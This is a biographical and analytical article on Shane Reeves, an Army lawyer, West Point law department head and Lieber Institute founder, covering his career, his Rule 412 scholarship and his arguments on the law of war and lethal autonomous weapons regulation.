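# Shane R. Reeves: Army judge advocate, West Point law professor and founder of the Lieber Institute

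## Who is Shane Reeves, and how did he become an Army lawyer?

Shane R. Reeves is an American lawyer and retired Army brigadier general from Rock Springs, Wyoming, who became president of the University of Wyoming on July 1, 2026. For the previous five years he was academic dean of the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, where he had earlier headed the Department of Law and founded the Lieber Institute, a research centre on the law of war. His Army career lasted thirty years (WyoFile, 2026). In *Incoming University Of Wyoming President Wants To Build Bridges, Dissolve Drama* (McFarland, 2026), he calls his background "eclectic". He began as a tank officer and did not practise law until 2003.

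### Judge advocates and the law they apply

A judge advocate is a commissioned officer who serves as a lawyer in the U.S. armed forces. Most judge advocates are not judges. The Army's belong to the Judge Advocate General's Corps, and young ones can expect to change both offices and kinds of law every year or two. They help soldiers and their families with wills, leases, debts and divorces, which the Army calls legal assistance. They also prosecute and defend at courts-martial, the military's criminal trials, and advise commanders in garrison and in war. The U.S. Naval War College, in a biography of another Army lawyer, describes the job of a regiment's judge advocate as "Command Legal Advisor/In-House Counsel". Like a company's lawyer, a judge advocate in that job gives advice but leaves the decision to the commander.

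In war, much of that advice concerns the law of armed conflict, the body of international law that governs how the parties fight. (Many lawyers call it international humanitarian law.) States made it, partly by treaty and partly by custom, and it binds both sides whoever started the war. Four principles run through it:

- Distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians as such.
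- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- Military necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, so long as no rule of the law forbids it.
- Humanity forbids suffering and destruction that serve no legitimate military purpose.

If an enemy mortar crew is firing from the roof of an apartment block, necessity gives the commander a reason to attack. Under distinction, the crew is a lawful target but the residents are not. Proportionality requires the commander to weigh the residents likely to die against the value of stopping the mortar fire, and humanity prohibits a weapon that would only make the crew's wounds worse.

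Reeves and Thurnher (2013), in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, describe the law of armed conflict as a balance between military necessity and humanity. They argue that the detailed rules already take both principles into account, so a soldier does not apply them as separate tests before firing. They were criticizing the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in their reading had turned the two principles into extra limits on the use of force.

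### From Fort Irwin to law school

Reeves graduated from West Point in 1996 with a bachelor's degree in European history, according to *Board of Trustees Selects Reeves as UW President* (2026), the university's announcement as published by its search firm, Parker Executive Search. WyoFile's report appears to count a bachelor's in science as a second degree, but the two are the same, because West Point awards a Bachelor of Science to graduates in every major.

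He was commissioned in armor, the Army's tank branch, and joined the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment at Fort Irwin, in the California desert. The regiment plays the enemy in mock battles against other Army units preparing to deploy. The most exact record of his time there is an author's note in the Military Law Review (2008), a journal of the Army's legal school whose contributors supply their past assignments. Reeves led an armor platoon in C Troop from 1997 to 1998. He was then fire support officer of the regiment's 1st Squadron until 1999, planning artillery and mortar fire for a unit the size of a battalion, and executive officer, or second in command, of A Troop until 2000. The university's statement that he led soldiers "at the platoon and troop levels" is fair if it isn't read to mean that he commanded a troop.

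These dates do not fit well with his official biography, West Point's *BG Shane Reeves*, which lists seven years as an armor officer in the regiment at Fort Irwin. The dates in the author's note allow about four, counting from his commission in 1996. Law school accounts for the three-year difference almost exactly, since the Juris Doctor, the standard American law degree, normally takes three years. He received his from the College of William and Mary in Virginia in 2003.

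A speaker biography for WyTeacherCon, a 2026 conference in Wyoming, says the Army selected him for its Funded Legal Education Program, which sends serving officers to law school on active duty, at the Army's expense, in return for further service. That fits the university's count of thirty years in uniform, which runs without a break from 1996 to 2026 and so must include his time as a student. He probably remained an armor officer officially until he changed branches in 2003. If so, he could be said to have spent "seven years as an Armor Officer", but not all of them "at Ft. Irwin", since he spent three at law school in Virginia.

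According to the same biography, he was in the top ten percent of his law school class and on the school's student-edited law review. Speakers usually supply these biographies themselves, and West Point's biography of him includes neither detail, but nothing contradicts either one.

### Fort Riley and Iraq

Reeves joined the Judge Advocate General's Corps in 2003 and started as a legal assistance attorney with the 24th Infantry Division at Fort Riley, Kansas. New judge advocates often learn to work with clients in legal assistance. In 2004 he was chief of legal assistance, running the office that advises soldiers and their families on private legal problems. Later biographies leave out the first job and begin with this one.

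From 2004 to 2006 he was brigade judge advocate of the 3rd Brigade, 1st Armored Division, the senior lawyer in a formation of several thousand soldiers, answering to its commander on matters from discipline to targeting. Lieber Institute's *BG Shane Reeves* places the job at Taji, a large base north of Baghdad. The author's note lists both Fort Riley and Taji, so he spent only part of those two years in Iraq. While there, according to the university's announcement, he advised commanders on operations, detainee prosecutions and international law. Detainee cases involve both the law of war and criminal law, because soldiers who capture a suspect under the law of war must also gather evidence that a criminal court will accept. The Army awarded him the Bronze Star for his service in Iraq.

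He returned to Fort Riley and served as senior trial counsel of the 1st Infantry Division from 2006 to 2007. "Trial counsel" is the military's term for a prosecutor, and the senior trial counsel takes the hardest cases and guides the other prosecutors.

His early writing drew on this kind of practice. In November 2005 he published an article in *The Army Lawyer* on non-judicial punishment, which lets a commander punish minor offences without a trial. The subtitle, "Why Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Makes Sense", summarises its argument. His next publication, apart from a review of a book on Nixon and Kissinger, was also about criminal procedure.

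### The article on Rule 412

In 2007 Reeves entered the graduate course at the Judge Advocate General's Legal Center and School in Charlottesville, Virginia, where the Army trains its lawyers. He received a Master of Laws in military law in 2008. As part of the degree, he wrote a 44-page article, "Time to Fine-Tune Military Rule of Evidence 412", which the Military Law Review published that summer. He was a major by then.

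Rule 412 is the military's rape-shield rule. Before 1978, a defence lawyer in a federal rape trial could question the complainant about her sexual past more or less at will. Congress ended the practice with the Privacy Protection for Rape Victims Act, and the military adopted a rule modelled on the federal one. Rule 412 bars evidence of an alleged victim's other sexual behaviour or sexual predisposition, with three exceptions. A party may offer such evidence to show that someone else was the source of semen, an injury or other physical evidence. The defence may offer evidence of past sexual behaviour with the accused to prove consent, and the prosecution may also offer evidence of that behaviour. Finally, the judge must admit any such evidence if excluding it would violate the accused's constitutional rights.

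Reeves thought the rule failed in both directions, and he proposed one change to help prosecutors and another to help defendants.

The change for prosecutors concerned child abuse. Children often cannot or will not testify, so the government may have to rely on signs of abuse, such as sexual behaviour unusual for the child's age, and on an expert to explain their significance. But Rule 412 applies whichever side offers the evidence, so a defence lawyer can use a rule meant to protect victims to keep the jury from hearing evidence that a child was abused. None of the three exceptions helps, because the behaviour does not involve the accused. Reeves proposed a fourth, which would let the prosecution use such evidence if the victim or a guardian consented at a closed hearing. The judge would also have to find that the evidence was relevant and that the danger of unfair prejudice did not substantially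 outweigh its value.

He based much of this on a telephone interview with Helen Swan, a social worker in Kansas City who had conducted more than 2,300 forensic interviews with children. This was still only one person's experience, and Reeves acknowledged in a footnote that some writers deny that sexual abuse has any clear behavioural signs. His legal point does not depend on who is right, because a judge can exclude the evidence if it is weak, whereas Rule 412 excluded it regardless of its strength.

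The change for defendants was to delete the balancing test in Rule 412. Even when defence evidence fell within an exception, the judge could admit it only if its probative value, its power to prove something, outweighed the danger of unfair prejudice. Rule 403 already allows a judge to exclude evidence from either side when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. The Rule 412 test was stricter and applied only to the defence. Reeves called it redundant, because the exceptions were so narrow that evidence which satisfied one would nearly always deserve admission. The test made even less sense for the constitutional exception, because evidence must be relevant, material and vital to the defence to qualify, and no judge could lawfully exclude such evidence after weighing it.

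Congress had dropped the same test from federal criminal trials in 1994, so Reeves looked into why the military still had it. He found a working-group memorandum from November of that year that read, "There seems to be no good reason to delete it." He also interviewed Frederic Borch, a retired colonel who had sat on the group. Borch told him that they had kept the test out of caution, because it was unclear at the time whether Rule 403 applied. This is the best research in the article, and it strengthens his case considerably by showing that the military had no considered reason for departing from the federal rule. The Army's own appeals court had also recommended abolishing the test, in 2004.

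Three years later, the military's highest court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, considered the test and partly agreed with Reeves. In *U.S. v. Gaddis* (2011), a sergeant convicted of abusing his stepdaughter argued that the test was unconstitutional. The judges upheld it but called its current wording "needlessly confusing". They also held that it could never keep out evidence that the Constitution requires, which is close to what Reeves had argued about the constitutional exception.

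The court was troubled by an amendment, in force from October 2007, that told judges to weigh the evidence against prejudice "to the alleged victim's privacy". Reeves's article, published the following summer, quotes the older text as the current rule. The court called that older version "eminently workable". This does not refute Reeves, who objected that the test was superfluous, not that it was unworkable, but he had missed the newer wording, which was more open to criticism. Johnson (2014) was still debating the test in *Military Rule of Evidence 412*, asking whether "too much balancing" could tip the scales of justice.

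### Charlottesville and Special Operations

Reeves stayed in Charlottesville to teach in the International and Operational Law department. Operational law is the mix of foreign, domestic and international rules that affect military operations. The posting was odd for someone whose articles had all dealt with military justice, and it led him to the subject he later became known for. The university's announcement lists courses in constitutional and military law, jurisprudence, legal theory, international law and rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when troops may use force. Official biographies call him a professor there, though his title in 2008 was associate professor.

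His remaining legal post outside West Point was at Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, that controls the military's most secretive counterterrorism units. He was deputy staff judge advocate, the second-ranking lawyer on the commander's staff. WyTeacherCon gives his title as "Deputy Legal Advisor", and West Point's biography gives the location as "Ft. Liberty", Fort Bragg's name from 2023 to 2025. No public source describes his work there. A Federalist Society biography of another officer, once chief deputy legal adviser to the NATO force in Kosovo, gives some idea of what such a deputy handles: the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement, international agreements, spending rules and claims.

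The biographies do not date this post either, but he was most likely at Fort Bragg around 2010 or 2011, shortly before he moved to West Point. The post is missing from the list of past assignments in the author's note, so it came after the summer of 2008. When West Point (2021) announced his appointment as dean, it listed the post last among his legal jobs, after Charlottesville. The university dates his move to West Point to 2011, and West Point credits him with ten years of teaching in its law department before he left for the dean's office in May 2021, which leaves no room for a tour in North Carolina. If "ten years" is a round number, though, he could have served there briefly after the move.

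## What did he build at West Point's Department of Law?

Reeves joined the Department of Law in 2011, became deputy head under Colonel David Wallace in 2015, and took over as professor and head in 2020. The Lieber Institute was the main thing he built there, with others, and he did most of that work as Wallace's deputy.

### From deputy to head

Most Army officers at West Point serve a tour of duty there and then move on, but a department head is a permanent professor. Permanent professors may stay until the age of 64 if the Secretary of the Army agrees. Officers apply for these posts, and a committee weighs their experience, leadership, teaching, promise as scholars and personal attributes, according to West Point's *Permanent Faculty Positions*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the President appoints permanent professors with the consent of the Senate.

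Under the U.S. Code, a permanent professor becomes head of a department on becoming its senior professor, without a separate appointment. The post carries the grade of colonel, but Reeves already had that rank. Just Security's *Lt. Col. Shane Reeves*, an undated author page on a national security law site, lists him as a lieutenant colonel and deputy head. Lawfare's *Shane Reeves*, also undated, lists him as a colonel and still deputy head.

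Both pages list him as an associate professor. This does not show whether he was a permanent professor while he was deputy, because officers at West Point can hold an academic rank alongside their military appointment. If he was a permanent professor, he probably became head automatically when Wallace left.

The Senate must have confirmed him as a professor before the spring of 2021, since the U.S. Code reserves the dean's post for permanent professors who have headed a department. His official biographies don't date that vote. The Congressional Record's *Executive Reports of Committee* (2021) lists him on April 27, but for his promotion to brigadier general, which the Armed Services Committee recommended shortly before he became dean.

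### Why the institute bears Lieber's name

The Lieber Institute began in 2016 as part of the West Point Center for the Rule of Law, which also brings judges, scholars and officials to lecture to cadets. The date comes from a May 2022 fundraising brochure, the West Point Association of Graduates' *Lieber Institute for Law & Land Warfare*. BYU Law's *Eric Talbot Jensen*, a curriculum vitae, lists Jensen as a senior fellow of the institute from 2016, which fits that date.

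Francis Lieber was a Prussian who fought against Napoleon as a teenager, emigrated to the United States in 1827 and became a professor at Columbia. In 1862 the Union Army's general-in-chief, Henry Halleck, asked him about the legal status of men the Confederates were sending out disguised as civilians. Lieber replied with a pamphlet on guerrillas, then suggested that the President issue rules on urgent questions that Army regulations didn't cover. He and a board of officers finished the rules in the spring of 1863, and Lincoln approved them as General Orders No. 100, now better known as the Lieber Code. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, and Colonel Joshua Berry tell this story in *Francis Lieber's Living Legacy* (Articles of War, 2020).

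The code governed how Union soldiers treated civilians and prisoners and which methods of fighting they could use. It required humane treatment of prisoners regardless of race, a contested issue because Black soldiers were fighting for the Union. Historians generally regard it as the first modern codification of the law of war. Other countries copied it, and the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 built on it.

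The name also has a link to West Point through Lieber's son, Guido Norman Lieber, who fought for the Union and became the academy's second Professor of Law in 1878. He taught cadets the law of war until 1882 and later became Judge Advocate General of the Army. His father had tried to have West Point teach the subject in 1859 and, by Pede and Berry's account, failed despite General Winfield Scott's support. The Lieber Institute's own history dates such teaching to 1858, as part of a new course in military law. Whichever is right, cadets were studying the code in 1863, soon after the Army issued it.

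### The problem it was meant to address

The institute's founders thought that the law of armed conflict works only if its rules are clear and the people who fight accept them. Its statement of purpose describes "a troubling lack of unanimity in the international community" about what the law requires. The institute tries to address this by bringing together people who usually debate the law separately, such as military lawyers, professors, government advisers and humanitarian organisations.

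Pede and Berry warned more bluntly that, with so many people now writing about the law of war, readers may no longer be able to tell the law as it stands from the law as some writers would like it to be. They accused unnamed "actors" of flooding the literature on purpose to make a disputed view look like a consensus. Customary international law grows out of what states do, and the American military acts partly on its lawyers' advice, so if those lawyers publish little, others will describe the law that they help shape.

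This is close to the complaint that Reeves and Thurnher had made against the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2013. There is some truth in the view that the Army set up the institute to argue its side, since officers hold many of its posts and the Army has a clear interest in the outcome. But Pede and Berry also called outside perspectives "essential", and the institute has acted on this. Its partners include the Red Cross committee and Harvard and Columbia law schools, and its first director of research and publications, Sasha Radin, came from the committee. Its publications carry a notice that they are not official statements of the Army or the Defense Department.

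### In what sense he founded it

Biographies differ on Reeves's role in founding the Lieber Institute. The institute's website lists him as "Founder", while the WPAOG Podcast, from the graduates' association, uses "co-founded". West Point's biography calls him "a founding member and Director", and he appears elsewhere as co-director and as inaugural director. The WyTeacherCon biography makes the strongest claim, crediting him with founding the institute "As Head of the Department of Law".

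That last version cannot be right. In 2016 Reeves was deputy head and would not become head for another four years. An institute inside the department would have needed the support of Wallace, who was then the department's head. Lawfare's *David Wallace* confirms that he held that post but doesn't give dates. Wallace later wrote the preface to the institute's first book.

"Founding member" is the safest description of Reeves's role in creating the Lieber Institute. It comes from the institute's *Announcement* (2021) of his appointment as dean, which his own colleagues wrote to praise him. They had every reason to call him the sole founder if he was, but they didn't. They also called him co-director, so he shared the job of running the institute. "Founder", the title on the website, is a fair courtesy title for a leading member of the group, but it gives him too much credit if taken literally.

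The biographies that describe Reeves as a founding member do not name the other founders. Jensen was at the institute from its first year. So was Ronald Alcala, a judge advocate on the law faculty, according to the launch post of Articles of War (2020). Winston Williams, another Army lawyer, was working with Reeves on the institute's books by 2018 and is a co-director today. All three could plausibly have been founders, but nothing shows that any of them held that title or that Williams was co-director at the same time as Reeves.

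### The workshop and the books

Each autumn the institute holds an invitation-only workshop on a subject chosen by that year's Lieber Scholar, a visiting expert. Participants send draft chapters to the scholar and a West Point editor beforehand, then meet to debate them. Oxford University Press publishes the chapters as a book in the Lieber Studies series, which also includes books by one or two authors.

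DVIDS, the American military's news service, reported on one of these workshops, from a year when the scholar was Jelena Pejic, a former senior legal adviser at the Red Cross committee. Her West Point counterpart, Margaret Kotlik, said they had picked a subject on which "there was not a lot of scholarship". One question they discussed was whether states must keep military data apart from civilian data, so that an attack on one does not damage the other. Pejic and Kotlik then edited *Civilian Protection in Armed Conflict*, the eleventh volume of the series, published in April 2025.

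The first volume, the 552-page *Complex Battlespaces*, appeared in December 2018. Its fourteen chapters cover subjects such as prisoners of war in Ukraine, human shields, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Reeves wrote none of them. The masthead in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 1* lists Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, as general editor, and Reeves and Williams as managing editors. Williams and Christopher Ford, also an Army lawyer, edited the book itself. According to the library catalogue CiNii, Reeves was still a managing editor on volumes published in 2020 and 2021, and Radin had joined him and Williams by then.

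A managing editor's job is mostly to keep a series running, and he and his colleagues did that well. The Lieber Institute lists a thirteenth volume, on the Indo-Pacific, dated June 2026, which makes thirteen books in under eight years, the last several after Reeves had left the department.

### Teaching cadets

West Point was teaching the law of armed conflict long before 2016. Every cadet studies it in a required course on constitutional and military law, and law majors must take a full course in it. The department added an elective in the advanced law of armed conflict in 2018 and another in cyber law in 2019, and it planned more sections of international law and national security law to meet demand. The West Point Association of Graduates credits the institute with driving this part of the curriculum. Reeves was deputy head in both years, so he contributed to the expansion, but Wallace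 ran the department.

Much of the institute's teaching takes place outside these courses. Every year West Point and Emory University, in Atlanta, run a simulation in which teams of cadets receive an armed conflict scenario, work out which international and domestic rules apply, and brief an imaginary commander. According to the Lieber Institute's *Education*, professors from both institutions and serving judge advocates oversee it. The cadets are in effect doing a judge advocate's job for the day, and although few of them will become military lawyers, many will later be commanders who receive such briefings.

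Cadets also compete against other military academies in Sanremo, Italy, and in a simulation run by the American Red Cross. Others travel with the law department to places in Europe and Asia where war crimes occurred, and meet survivors and local experts. The institute runs a summer course for scholars who have never served, on how the military plans operations and what legal problems come up.

In the brochure, the association sought $100,000 a year for the workshop and $36,000 a year for the war crimes trips. It also listed a "Total Endowment" of $8.2 million. This looks more like a target than money already raised, since the endowments and naming gift on offer come to $7.9 million.

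### Articles of War

In August 2020 the institute launched Articles of War, an online publication for short pieces on the law of armed conflict, with Reeves as its first co-editor-in-chief. The name, which Ford had suggested some years earlier, refers to the regulations that the Continental Congress issued to the Army in 1775. West Point taught a later version of them to cadets in the 1820s. The editors planned about one post a week and promised "quality over quantity". They wanted writers from universities, governments and the armed forces, and listed subjects ranging from detention and occupation to new weapons.

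Opinio Juris' *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Articles of War!* (2020), a notice on an established international law blog, called the new blog "ambitious" and described its first seven contributors as well known in the field. The writer was a friend of Radin, one of the two managing editors, so the notice was more a welcome than an independent review. The contributors were prominent, though, and included Schmitt, Pede and the law professors Ashley Deeks and Geoffrey Corn.

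By November the publication had finished a symposium, a set of linked posts, on the meaning of "attack", which the International Criminal Court had just been considering. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply mainly to attacks, so a broader definition makes those rules cover more of what soldiers do. The West Point Association of Graduates' *COL Reeves & Prof Watts Definition of "Attack" Overview* (2020) reported that Reeves and Sean Watts, a law professor, wrote the closing post on the long-term consequences of the court's action.

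By May 2022 the legal office at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, had praised the publication's series on the war between Russia and Ukraine as "a major facilitator to urgent and complex legal matters".

A year later, on May 5, 2023, the same office gave Reeves its Serge Lazareff Prize. Lazareff was Eisenhower's interpreter and legal adviser, then for many years a NATO lawyer who helped develop the agreement on the legal status of allied troops stationed in one another's countries. According to the summary of the award letter in the Lieber Institute's *NATO SHAPE Serge Lazareff Prize Awarded to Brigadier General Shane Reeves* (2023), Reeves received the prize for his "major role as a facilitator to urgent and complex legal matters" for NATO's lawyers and for his leadership as dean.

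The first reason repeats the earlier praise for the Ukraine series almost word for word, and the letter as summarised does not name any particular matter he handled. NATO was probably honouring him partly for the publication's work. Russia's full-scale invasion began nine months after he left the department, so much of the credit probably belongs to the editors and writers who covered it.

### The institute without him

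In July 2024, when Reeves was dean, the academy combined the department he had headed with philosophy to form the Department of Law and Philosophy. West Point (2024) explained that new technologies and new kinds of warfare were pushing the law of armed conflict to its limits, and that graduates would need both law and ethics to handle unforeseen problems. The Lieber Institute moved into the new department and now usually calls itself the institute for "Law and Warfare" rather than "Law and Land Warfare".

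Other people now run the institute. Williams co-directs it and heads the law side of the department, according to West Point's *Law & Philosophy*. Berry and Watts are editors-in-chief of Articles of War, and Alcala is an executive editor. In June 2025 the institute signed a cooperation agreement with the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, which organises the academies' competition. The two plan to research together, take part in each other's events and share training materials, according to the Italian institute's *Strengthening cooperation on dissemination of IHL*.

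## What has he argued about the law of war and autonomous weapons?

Reeves's most consistent argument is that the law of war only works if the states that fight under it find it realistic. In 2013 he used this argument to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2021 he and two colleagues doubted that states would ever agree to regulate such weapons.

The Lieber Institute credits him with more than 30 articles and book chapters in academic publications, including the *Texas Law Review* and the *Berkeley Journal of International Law*. He also edited and contributed to a book, *U.S. Military Operations: Law, Policy, and Practice*. He often wrote with other military lawyers. In "Lawful Targets", a 2011 essay, he and Jeremy Marsh defended the killings of Osama bin Laden and Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born al-Qaeda cleric. In *So You're Telling Me There's A Chance*, he and Garrie considered how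 the international rules on state responsibility might allow companies to respond to cyber attacks by foreign governments. *Five Legal Takeaways from the Syrian War* (2019), written with Alcala, borrowed the form of the Army's after action reports, in which units record what they learned from an operation.

### Military necessity and humanity

In June 2013, Reeves and Jeffrey Thurnher, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught at the Naval War College, published an article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* on the balance between military necessity and humanity. They accepted that giving necessity too much weight had led to atrocities like those of the Second World War. But they thought the current danger was giving humanity too much weight, because this produces rules that armies can't follow, and states then stop taking the law seriously. They wanted states to keep control of the law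 instead of yielding it to "unaccountable ideologues".

Much of the argument depends on the claim that strict rules reduce compliance, but the evidence for that claim is thin. Their footnote cites an earlier article by Reeves and Rob Barnsby, and they don't name a state that abandoned a rule because it was too humane.

Their most detailed example is whether soldiers must try to capture an enemy before killing him. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance against using more force than necessary, even on a lawful target. Many of the experts it had consulted withdrew their support, partly over this point. Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, reached a similar conclusion by reading Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, as protecting defenceless enemies. In his view, a soldier who can safely capture an unarmed enemy fighter may have a duty to do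 so.

Reeves and Thurnher denied any such duty. A soldier must accept a clear surrender and spare an enemy too badly wounded to fight, but does not have to offer the enemy a chance to give up. They replied to Goodman that the treaty's final text lacks the language he needed, and that the negotiating records show no agreement on it. A government may still order its own troops to consider capture first, as the United States did for drone strikes outside active war zones, but a policy adopted for political or operational reasons does not become law for everyone else.

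The cyber example is weaker. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide to the law of cyber warfare by independent experts, had restated an old rule that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some journalists were shocked that this could include hackers. Reeves and Thurnher were right that the rule wasn't new, but bad press does little to threaten a settled rule, and they themselves thought the critics were unlikely to succeed.

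### Against a ban, in 2013

Autonomous weapons were the remaining example. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that they could not comply with the law of armed conflict, in part because a machine could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. In April 2013 it and other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Reeves and Thurnher objected that Human Rights Watch had confused two kinds of illegality. A weapon is unlawful in itself if no one could ever use it lawfully. Otherwise its legality depends on how and where someone uses it. They cited Schmitt's reply to the same report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013), for this distinction. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians might still be lawful underwater or in an empty desert, where there are no civilians.

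They also called a ban "exceedingly premature" because nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon, and the technology might protect civilians better than existing weapons do. If so, a ban would take away a tool for reducing civilian deaths.

The desert example answers the claim that every autonomous weapon is already illegal, but not the case for a ban, which would change the law. States are free to prohibit a weapon that has some lawful uses. Supporters of a ban could say that armies rarely confine a useful weapon to the desert, and that a complete prohibition is easier to check than a rule about where the weapon may be used. Reeves and Thurnher's argument about timing is better, though it also counts against optimism about the weapons, since nobody could know in 2013 that they would become more accurate.

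They were also a little generous to the Pentagon. To show that states were already acting responsibly, they wrote that a 2012 American directive required human judgment "over every decision to use lethal force". The text quoted in their footnote requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That could allow a person to approve a mission and leave the individual attacks to the machine. They rightly stressed that the directive also required two legal reviews of each weapon as a safeguard, one before formal development and one before troops receive it.

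The pressure came from a United Nations investigator as well as from campaigners. Reeves and Thurnher acknowledged in a footnote that the investigator, Christof Heyns, had recommended in April 2013 that states suspend research on autonomous weapons until they agreed on a legal framework.

### Why a treaty would be hard to reach

Eight years later Reeves returned to the subject with Ronald Alcala and Amy McCarthy, both colleagues in the Department of Law. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* examined why the UN talks had achieved so little. The article appeared in volume 27 of the *Southwestern Journal of International Law* and went online in March 2021, two months before Reeves became dean.

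A group of government experts had been meeting since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which states add separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The experts had not even agreed whether autonomous weapons needed new law. Reeves and colleagues saw three obstacles: states defined the weapons differently, they disagreed about whether existing law was enough, and the weapons had features that made governments reluctant to give them up.

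The definitions differ widely. Suppose a sailor switches on a ship's gun, which then finds and shoots down incoming missiles while the sailor watches and can stop it.

- The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. It expressly includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, so the gun counts.
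- The Red Cross committee asks whether a weapon has autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. The gun probably counts here too.
- Britain's definition, from 2018, required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The gun understands nothing of the kind, so it does not count.

Human Rights Watch uses yet another definition, which counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous only when the supervision is too limited to matter. A treaty that used the American wording would cover weapons that many navies already rely on, while one that used the British wording would not. Reeves and colleagues concluded that meaningful regulation is impossible without a shared understanding of the technology. The lack of one is probably not a sufficient reason to put off talks, because negotiators often settle definitions during them, but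 it is a good reason to expect the talks to be slow.

They considered the disagreement over existing law an even greater challenge. At least 26 states had called for a ban. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. The United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and Turkey opposed a ban, and the American, British and Russian governments did not want to negotiate any treaty.

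The United States argued that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon, and that more precise targeting could help armies obey it. Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found that most major military powers opposed new rules and were confident that the existing ones were sufficient. Reeves and colleagues wrote that there were "strong arguments" for this view, provided that states interpret and apply the law properly.

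Critics reply that some of the law's tests require human judgment. Proportionality is the hardest of these. In the earlier example of a mortar crew on an apartment roof, a machine would have to weigh the residents' lives against the value of silencing the mortar, and no formula exists for that. Defenders of existing law can answer that if a machine can't make that judgment, the law already forbids a commander to use it where the judgment is needed.

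That answer is sound, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to kill, a court may struggle to find anyone guilty. Reeves and colleagues cited the law professor Jens David Ohlin, who thought international law was well prepared for intentional war crimes committed with such weapons but perhaps not for reckless ones. A treaty could address this without banning any weapons. It could also require "meaningful human control", or specify what a commander must know before using a weapon or whether an operator must be able to override it.

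Some lawyers outside the Army also favoured this middle course. Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, drew on the rules for landmines to argue that regulation would probably do more than a ban to make the weapons comply with international law.

### Watts's six factors

For the remaining obstacle, Reeves and colleagues borrowed a method from Sean Watts, a law professor who had written with Reeves for Articles of War. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons*, Watts (2015) studied past attempts to control weapons to find features that predicted success. Reeves and colleagues applied six of those features to autonomous weapons.

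States seldom give up weapons that work, so autonomous weapons are less likely to be regulated if they prove effective. They could bring faster reactions, greater endurance and fewer military casualties, and could operate where an enemy has cut communications. Much of this was still speculation in 2021, according to the article.

Medical compatibility doesn't favor regulation either. States have been more willing to restrict weapons that cause wounds doctors can't treat, such as those that leave plastic fragments invisible to X-rays. An autonomous weapon can fire ordinary bullets, which cause wounds doctors know how to treat.

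The effect of a weapon's novelty on regulation is harder to judge, and Reeves and colleagues left it undecided. Armies tend to accept a weapon with a familiar predecessor, such as the catapult for the missile, and states broadly regulated chemical and biological weapons, which had no such predecessor. But submarines and nuclear weapons were also new, and states resisted limits on them.

States accept limits more easily on weapons that their forces don't yet use. The article cites the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radar and destroys it, and a report that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons able to select targets. Yet its opening pages state that fully automated lethal weapons "have not yet been fielded". The Harpy seems to meet the American definition, so even whether regulators are too late depends on which definition is used.

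Reeves and colleagues thought the disruptiveness of autonomous weapons might help win support for one kind of regulation, limits on sale and transfer. Strong states have been willing to restrict weapons that threaten their position. They may not fear autonomous weapons in one another's hands enough to give up their own, but they have reason to keep them from armed groups and hostile smaller states. Reeves and his colleagues noted that in 2017 the Islamic State used modified commercial drones to carry out between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month in Iraq and Syria.

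Notoriety favours regulation most clearly. In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries in late 2018, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 percent of respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons, 22 percent supported it and 17 percent were unsure. In the United States, 52 percent were opposed. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz had found that opposition depends on the question. Americans became more supportive when they understood that the weapons would protect American troops, and a government would probably present them that way.

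Reeves and colleagues concluded that attempts at regulation "may ultimately prove unsuccessful". The six factors alone don't establish this, because they support different conclusions and the article doesn't weight them. The conclusion makes most sense if the weapons' effectiveness outweighs public opinion, which is plausible for the states that build them.

A more serious gap is that the article's forecast leaves out three principles that, as the article itself reports, Watts considered better predictors than any of the six factors: unnecessary suffering, discrimination (another name for distinction) and honor. Discrimination was the principle Human Rights Watch had used to attack autonomous weapons, so leaving it out may have made regulation look less likely.

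In a footnote, Reeves and colleagues cautioned that most of Watts's cases were attempts to ban a weapon completely, whereas they expected any agreement on autonomous weapons to be a legal framework. They added that Watts had studied single weapons, while "autonomous weapons" could include aircraft, drones and missile defences. The first caution matters less than it seems, because some of those attempts ended in partial rules. For example, several states wanted to ban incendiary weapons, but a 1980 protocol only restricts their use near civilians.

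Watts had already applied his method to this subject in *Autonomous weapons* (2016). He also judged a treaty or a pre-emptive ban unlikely in the near future, but mainly because it was uncertain whether the weapons would be effective, whereas Reeves and colleagues reasoned from their expected effectiveness. The two explanations are compatible, since a state may refuse to give up a weapon either because it works or because it might. Still, Reeves and colleagues should have discussed the difference. They never cite Watts's article, although they cite another from the same journal volume.

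### What the article recommends

The 2021 article is mainly a forecast. It calls the danger from autonomous weapons "stark", a word that would have been out of place in the 2013 piece, but it doesn't endorse a ban or propose a treaty text. It is clearly sympathetic to existing law, but its phrase "strong arguments" is milder than anything Reeves and Thurnher wrote about their opponents, perhaps because Reeves had different co-authors.

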